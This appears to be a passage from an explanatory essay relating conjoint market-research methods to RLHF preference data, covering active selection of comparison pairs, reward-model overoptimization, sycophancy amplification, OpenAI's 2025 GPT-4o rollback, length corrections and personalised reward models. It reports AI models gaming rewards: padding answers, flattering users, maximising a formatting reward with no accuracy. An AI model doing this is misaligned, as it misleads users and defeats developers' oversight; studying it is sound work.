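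This rule doesn't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A predicted chance of 50% can mean annotators are evenly split, or that the reward model wasn't trained on anything similar. Developers can separate the two by training several reward models on different parts of the data. If they all predict 50%, the pair is probably a toss-up, and paying for more answers will teach the developer little. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, an answer will help show which model is closest. Selecting pairs for balance alone also tends to favor nearly identical responses, where the answers are mostly noise.

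Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, chose the questions before collecting any answers. They describe each response by a list of numbers and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. They then calculate how often to ask each question to minimize the largest prediction error over all questions. Suppose 999 of 1,000 available pairs differ only in length and one differs only in accuracy. Random selection would ask about accuracy 0.1% of the time, while the optimal design would ask about it half the time. If ten numbers describe each response, the design needs at most 55 different questions, however many are available. On existing question-answering data, the method ranked answers better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

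No answer influences a later question in this design, so the design can't cause endogeneity bias. However, the developer can't adjust later questions in response to surprising answers, and has to assume that a weighted sum describes what people value.

Developers who choose pairs based on earlier answers can avoid the problem that Danaf and colleagues found by assigning those pairs to annotators at random. The problem arises when the system picks each person's options based on that same person's earlier choices. If some annotators' answers determine which pairs the developer selects, but the developer picks the next annotators at random, those annotators are still a fair sample. A chatbot that learns a user's taste and then asks that user to compare two answers in the preferred style is much more like the transport example. Its developer needs to keep each user's earliest comparisons and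 link them to the later ones.

### When no set of scores fits

The likelihood reply assumes that some set of scores could have produced the answers. This is doubtful for AI preference data because annotators want different things. When no set of scores fits, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives an approximation that favours the most common pairs, as Pukdee and colleagues proved. An active learning rule determines how common each pair is, so it also determines which approximation the developer gets, even though it still drops out of the likelihood.

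In the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to both a long one and a very long one, and all the annotators prefer the long answer to the very long one. When every pair is equally common, the Bradley–Terry model gives the long answer the highest score. If the developer uses utility balance, the software stops asking about the long and very long answers because it can already predict the choice. Once that pair appears less than a third as often as each of the others, the short answer gets the highest score instead. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting ten million more answers under either rule would not change the ranking it produces.

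Both rankings are computed correctly, but the developer never decided which one to aim for and picked the rule only to save money. A model that allowed for two groups of annotators could fit all three pairs, and the selection of pairs would then matter much less. Liu, Otter and Allenby's reply therefore holds if the developer's model is right, but is much weaker if the model is wrong.

This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the pairs come independently from a fixed source. An active rule changes the source as answers arrive, but it is hard to see why that would make a wrong model less sensitive to how the pairs are chosen.

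Even a correct model needs comparisons that link the responses together. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, the data can't show whether A is better than C. Pukdee and colleagues call this linking connectivity. They tested it with invented scores for 16 items, varying whether the losing response came mostly from the bad items or the good ones. Both extremes left the items poorly connected. Poor connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, although good connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. A rule that always seeks close contests risks poor connectivity because it compares good responses with good ones and bad with bad, so few pairs link the two groups.

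### When the trained model writes the next pair

Most developers adapt their questions to earlier answers, even if they never use active learning. The first round's answers shape what annotators see in the second, because the model updated on those answers generates the new responses.

Suppose the first round of comparisons overstates, by chance, how much annotators like length. After training, the model writes longer answers, and both responses in most new pairs are long. The information a comparison gives about length grows with the square of the difference in length between the two responses. If the typical difference falls from 300 words to 30, each new comparison gives about a hundredth as much information about length as an old one. The mistake survives because later comparisons barely test it, much as later questions in a polyhedral survey never test values that earlier answers ruled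 out.

This is a reason to keep the early comparisons when training later reward models. A reason to give them less weight is that they involve a style of response the model no longer produces. When no set of scores fits every comparison, fitting the early ones can make the scores less accurate for current responses. A developer who trains only on the latest round gets a better fit to current responses but loses most of the evidence about length.

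New pairs can ease this conflict. The developer can include some responses from earlier versions of the model, or ask the current one for a short answer and a long answer to the same request, so that later rounds keep testing what earlier ones seemed to settle. The developer can also decide which mix of pairs the scores should fit best, such as the mix in users' requests, and weight the data to match. If the active rule chose some kind of pair five times as often as it occurs in that mix, each comparison of that kind gets a weight of one fifth. Weighting can't make up for kinds of pairs that nobody compared, so the rule should give every kind some chance of being chosen.

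The developer can test whether active selection helps by training one reward model on actively chosen comparisons and another on the same number of randomly chosen ones. The developer then compares how accurately the two models predict annotators' choices on a held-out random sample of pairs from real requests. If the models disagree on a tenth of these pairs, about 2,500 pairs are enough to detect a difference of two percentage points in accuracy.

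## When the estimates become a training target

A reward model can predict annotators' choices well and still be a poor training target. Its accuracy is an average over the kinds of response people have compared, but training moves a language model towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of response nobody has compared. The same bias may therefore do much more harm in AI training than in market research.

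### The same error in a forecast and in training

Suppose, as before, that each extra hundred words raises the score of an answer about cycling bags by 0.3, with 0.2 coming from useful detail and 0.1 from the appearance of effort alone. After 400 words there is nothing useful left to add. Each further hundred words then makes the answer worse by 0.05, because it wastes the reader's time, but the appearance of effort still adds 0.1 to the score.

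| Length in words | Value to the reader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4,000 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

The error hardly matters when forecasting how people will choose between the 300-word and 400-word answers. If people judged by usefulness alone, 55% would pick the longer one, and the scores predict 57%. But a developer who trains on the scores and allows up to 4,000 words will get 4,000-word answers, which are worse for the reader than no answer.

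Training goes wrong when the bias is larger than the true loss from exploiting it. If every hundred words of padding lowered a response's true value to readers by 0.15 instead of 0.05, the score would also fall after 400 words, and training would settle on the right length despite the same error.

A company can make the same mistake if it has software search all 1,024 laptop bags for the one with the highest predicted profit, because the survey is likely to have overstated that bag's value. But the software can only combine features that were in the survey, whereas a language model can write text unlike anything in the comparisons. Someone also looks at the chosen bag before the company makes it, and the company can later tell from its sales if the choice was bad.

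### How far training can go before answers get worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. They needed to know the true value of every response, so they had a large reward model play the part of the annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then used the small models' scores either to train a language model or to pick the best of many drafts. As they pushed harder, the small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many drafts, the large model's score followed a simple formula:

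true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here a and b are constants, and d is the distance from the starting model. This distance is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different responses have changed. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to selections from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

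Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but these experiments covered only the mistakes that small models make when they learn from labels. Gao and colleagues note that real annotators can also give labels that don't match what people want, which is a separate source of error. The biases that survey researchers study would therefore add to the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

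Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later tested how much additional data helps, using a much larger model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the improvement followed this rule exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%, and another tenfold increase would add about 9%. The pattern also held when random error reversed a third of the labels.

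Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that a developer should let the model move further from its starting point as the number of comparisons grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The exact curve is less certain than the slow growth, because the plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some tests. They have not yet tested the law with human comparisons or by training a language model.

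Methods that train directly on chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve describes them.

### From a slight lean to a fixed habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training enlarges a bias. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In the simplest case, where every response with some habit scores higher than every response without it by the same gap, their result reduces to

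odds of the habit after training = odds before × exp(k × gap)

where k is the strength of training. A developer who penalises movement from the starting model less has a higher k.

Suppose a model writes long answers half the time, and long answers score 0.2 higher than short ones. With that gap, annotators choose the long answer 55% of the time, which a market researcher would call a slight preference. After training at a strength of 5, the model writes long answers 73% of the time, and at a strength of 20, 98%.

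By the same formula, training reduces a habit that scores badly. To test whether it would increase or reduce sycophancy, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several drafts made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of drafts. The same selection method made sycophancy less common on the remaining questions.

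Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own questions, because they may believe the misconception in the question. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a developer who replaces annotators with users gets judgments from people who know what they need, but those judgments will also favor answers that repeat the users' mistakes more often.

Training can amplify a bias that the raters don't share. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" when the request included the phrase "can you". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But the better answers usually contained the word, so the reward model learned to score it highly, and training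 raised the share of answers with the word from 19% to 100%. When people compared the answers in place of GPT-4.1, they also mostly chose those with the word.

Market researchers have the same problem with shop data, where better-equipped bags also cost more. They address it by varying the features independently, which here means showing good and bad answers both with and without the word. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word about equally good, the bias did not grow. When answers with the word were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 drafts still tripled the word's frequency, from 11% to 33%.

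Correcting only the reward model was not enough. When the researchers also selected drafts with four outside reward models that scored the word slightly negatively, the word still became more common because the best drafts contained it. A developer therefore has to change what the model writes as well as how the reward model scores it.

The researchers deliberately trained the starting model to link the word with quality, and they leave open whether such links arise naturally. But two ordinary models also used the word more often when trained on scores learned from the biased comparisons. The share of answers containing it rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other.

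### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI released a model with a problem of this kind on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

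OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the company changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The account better explains why nobody stopped the release. Before launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This resembles a market test, but like the new reward, it measured whether people liked an answer soon after reading it, so it couldn't reveal a bias it shared with the training data. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and relied on the favourable numbers.

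The episode also shows that a developer can correct a mistake quickly once people notice it. The rollback took about a day, whereas a company that has made 10,000 bags with the wrong handle is stuck with them. The greater harm from bias in AI training therefore depends partly on how long the bias goes unnoticed.

### Limits on how far the model may move

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual KL divergence penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model from going far past the point where the true score peaks, but did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit that is too weak can let the model's output degenerate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training failures, describes models that drift into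 repetitive nonsense while their reward holds steady or rises. A separate judge not used in training can catch this.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that such a penalty is enough if the errors in the scores are unrelated to true quality and extremely large errors are very rare. If large errors are more common, a model can earn an enormous score while hardly changing from the starting model. For example, the starting model might write a certain worthless response once in a million times, and that response might wrongly score a million points. Writing it once in a thousand times would add about 1,000 points to the average score, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.006, compared with about 0.19 for picking the better of two drafts.

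The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to make such extreme errors. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. The length error in the example is related to quality, since the longest answers have both the largest error and the lowest value.

### Corrections for length

The simplest correction subtracts points for every extra word. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the length penalty left both confidence and accuracy about the same. The researchers argue that several superficial features raise the score, so when a penalty cancels the gain from one, training pushes the model toward another.

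They also proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. The developer has to examine what the newly trained model writes and measure several traits, such as length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another.

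Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, had more success by shrinking the score instead of subtracting from it:

adjusted score = score / (1 + c × length / average length)

The average is taken over several answers to the same request, and c sets how strict the correction is. With c = 1, halving the length of an average-length answer that scores 0.9 raises its adjusted score from 0.45 to 0.60. If the answer scores 0.1, the adjusted score rises only from 0.05 to 0.07. Shortening a bad answer therefore gains little, whereas a fixed length penalty rewards brevity equally in good and bad answers. In training with a learned reward, a model trained with the correction improved its reward as much as one trained without it, while writing much shorter answers. With the correction, answers grew moderately while extra length helped, then became shorter as training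 went on.

This is good evidence that developers can control length without losing what training was meant to achieve. It doesn't rule out that another habit grew instead, which Lamparth and colleagues would ask about.

### Verifiable rewards and AI graders

For some requests, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, by comparing a maths solution with the known result or running tests on code. Annotators' tastes then don't affect the reward, but models still become wordy. Li and colleagues attribute this to long reasoning that only slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. On a set of competition problems, a model trained the ordinary way scored 87.2 and used about 5,800 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while one trained with their method scored 88.7 and used about 2,400.

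*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that rewarding brevity only in correct answers gave shorter and more accurate responses than rewarding it in all answers. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, another method that penalises length only in correct answers cut responses to about 1,300 tokens, and the score fell to 60.5.

Automated checks can also go wrong. *What Broke & Why* describes training in which the reward for correct formatting reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero. Either the model had learned the layout without the content, or the checking program could not read its answers. Programs also cannot check qualities such as whether a message of condolence is kind.

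For requests like that, a developer can have another AI model grade the responses under written rules. An AI grader doesn't get tired, and Shapira and colleagues think such methods could avoid inheriting annotators' biases. But AI graders have biases of their own. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes one that favoured long answers. Corrections made before training often failed to prevent the bias, so the developers watched for it during training and recalibrated the grader whenever the model being trained began to exploit it.

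Written criteria also leave gaps. In the experiment with the word "AI", GPT-4.1 graded for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the habit of mentioning AI spread anyway. A rule against needless mentions of AI might have stopped it, but someone would have had to notice the habit first. Neither case compares the same grader with and without written rules, so we can't tell from them how much the rules help.

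### How market researchers got back to individuals

All these safeguards assume that each response has one right score. Market researchers largely gave up the equivalent assumption about products. In early conjoint studies, respondents ranked or rated enough products for researchers to estimate each person's part-worths separately. A choice contains less information than a rating, so when choice surveys became the norm, researchers often pooled everyone's answers into a single set of part-worths. In the 1990s, Greg Allenby and other marketing researchers used hierarchical Bayes to estimate individual part-worths again.

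For a single feature, the method pulls each person's estimate towards the population average roughly as follows:

estimate = population average + w × (the person's own figure − population average)

w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

The spread is how much people really differ, and the error is the uncertainty in the person's own figure. Suppose a handle is worth $16 on average, with a spread of $8, and one respondent's sixteen answers give a figure of $40, with an error of $8. Then w is one half, and the estimate is $28. If the respondent had answered only four questions, the error would be about $16, w would be 0.2, and the estimate would be $20.80. Having fewer answers from a person pulls their estimate closer to the average.

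### Whether an average effect shows what most people want

Political scientists still mostly report average attribute effects, and many have taken a positive effect to mean that most people like the attribute. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that this reading can be wrong even when everyone chooses consistently.

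Suppose laptop bags differ only in whether they have a handle and whether they have a logo, and a survey combines these features at random. Sixty per cent of buyers care most about having a handle and, if two bags are the same on that, prefer the one without a logo. The other 40% care most about having a logo.

| Buyers | Share | Effect of the logo on their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Handle first, then no logo | 60% | −0.25 |
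| Logo first | 40% | +0.50 |
| Everyone | 100% | +0.05 |

The logo has a positive average effect even though most buyers would rather not have it. Those buyers consider the logo only when the two bags have the same handle, so their dislike decides fewer choices than the minority's preference for it.

Bansak and colleagues defended the average effect in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023). They argued that real candidates almost never differ in just one respect, so it makes sense to count how strongly people feel as well as which way they lean. The average effect correctly measures how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. In the bag example, adding a logo raises a bag's expected share against a random rival from 47.5% to 52.5%, which is what a manufacturer wants to know. Flavien Ganter (2023) argued that the average effect suits studies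 of what makes an option more likely to be chosen, but not studies of what people prefer.

The two sides agree on the mathematics. The average effect follows a version of the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they win against the others. A researcher who wants to know what most people prefer has to look at individuals, or compare bags that differ only in the logo.

### One reward model for everyone, or one for each person

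Echenique and colleagues point out that a pooled reward model also ends up with the Borda ranking when annotators differ, however many comparisons it learns from. The defence based on vote shares is weaker here because a chatbot user usually gets one answer. The developer therefore cares more about how good an answer is for the people who receive it than about how often it would beat its rivals.

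An answer can win more comparisons than another and still give less value on average. Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A over answer B by 2 points, and the other 40% value B over A by 6 points. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 53% of all comparisons and gets the higher score, even though B is better by 1.2 points on average. This happens because the S-shaped curve that turns values into choice probabilities is nearly flat at its ends, so the extra strength of the second group's preference hardly changes the data.

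Estimating everyone's values separately would not settle how to combine them. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method based only on people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by averaging strengths of preference, which they infer from response times. Averaging requires a unit of preference strength to mean the same for everyone, so they assume that all annotators are equally cautious.

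Personalised reward models are designed to avoid combining people's preferences. *LoRe* (Bose et al., 2025) learns a small set of scores from everyone's comparisons, then weights them differently for each user. If one shared score tracks detail and another tracks warmth, the model needs only two weights for a new user, and a few comparisons may be enough to estimate them. The paper reports better predictions for new users than earlier methods. Like hierarchical Bayes, the approach uses what it learns from the group to make up for how little it knows about the individual.

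Sparse data are still the main obstacle to estimating individual tastes, as the attempt with PRISM showed. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is better suited to the task. It includes many conversations per annotator and more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten people judged, so researchers can compare different people's choices from the same options.

Personalisation also changes the risk from training, because a score fitted to one user's approval can pick up that user's liking for flattery or for a particular mistaken belief, with no one else's answers to offset it. A few dozen comparisons also justify moving much less far from the starting model than a pooled dataset does. A developer could therefore let the weights for length, tone and detail vary by user, but keep the weight on accuracy the same for everyone.
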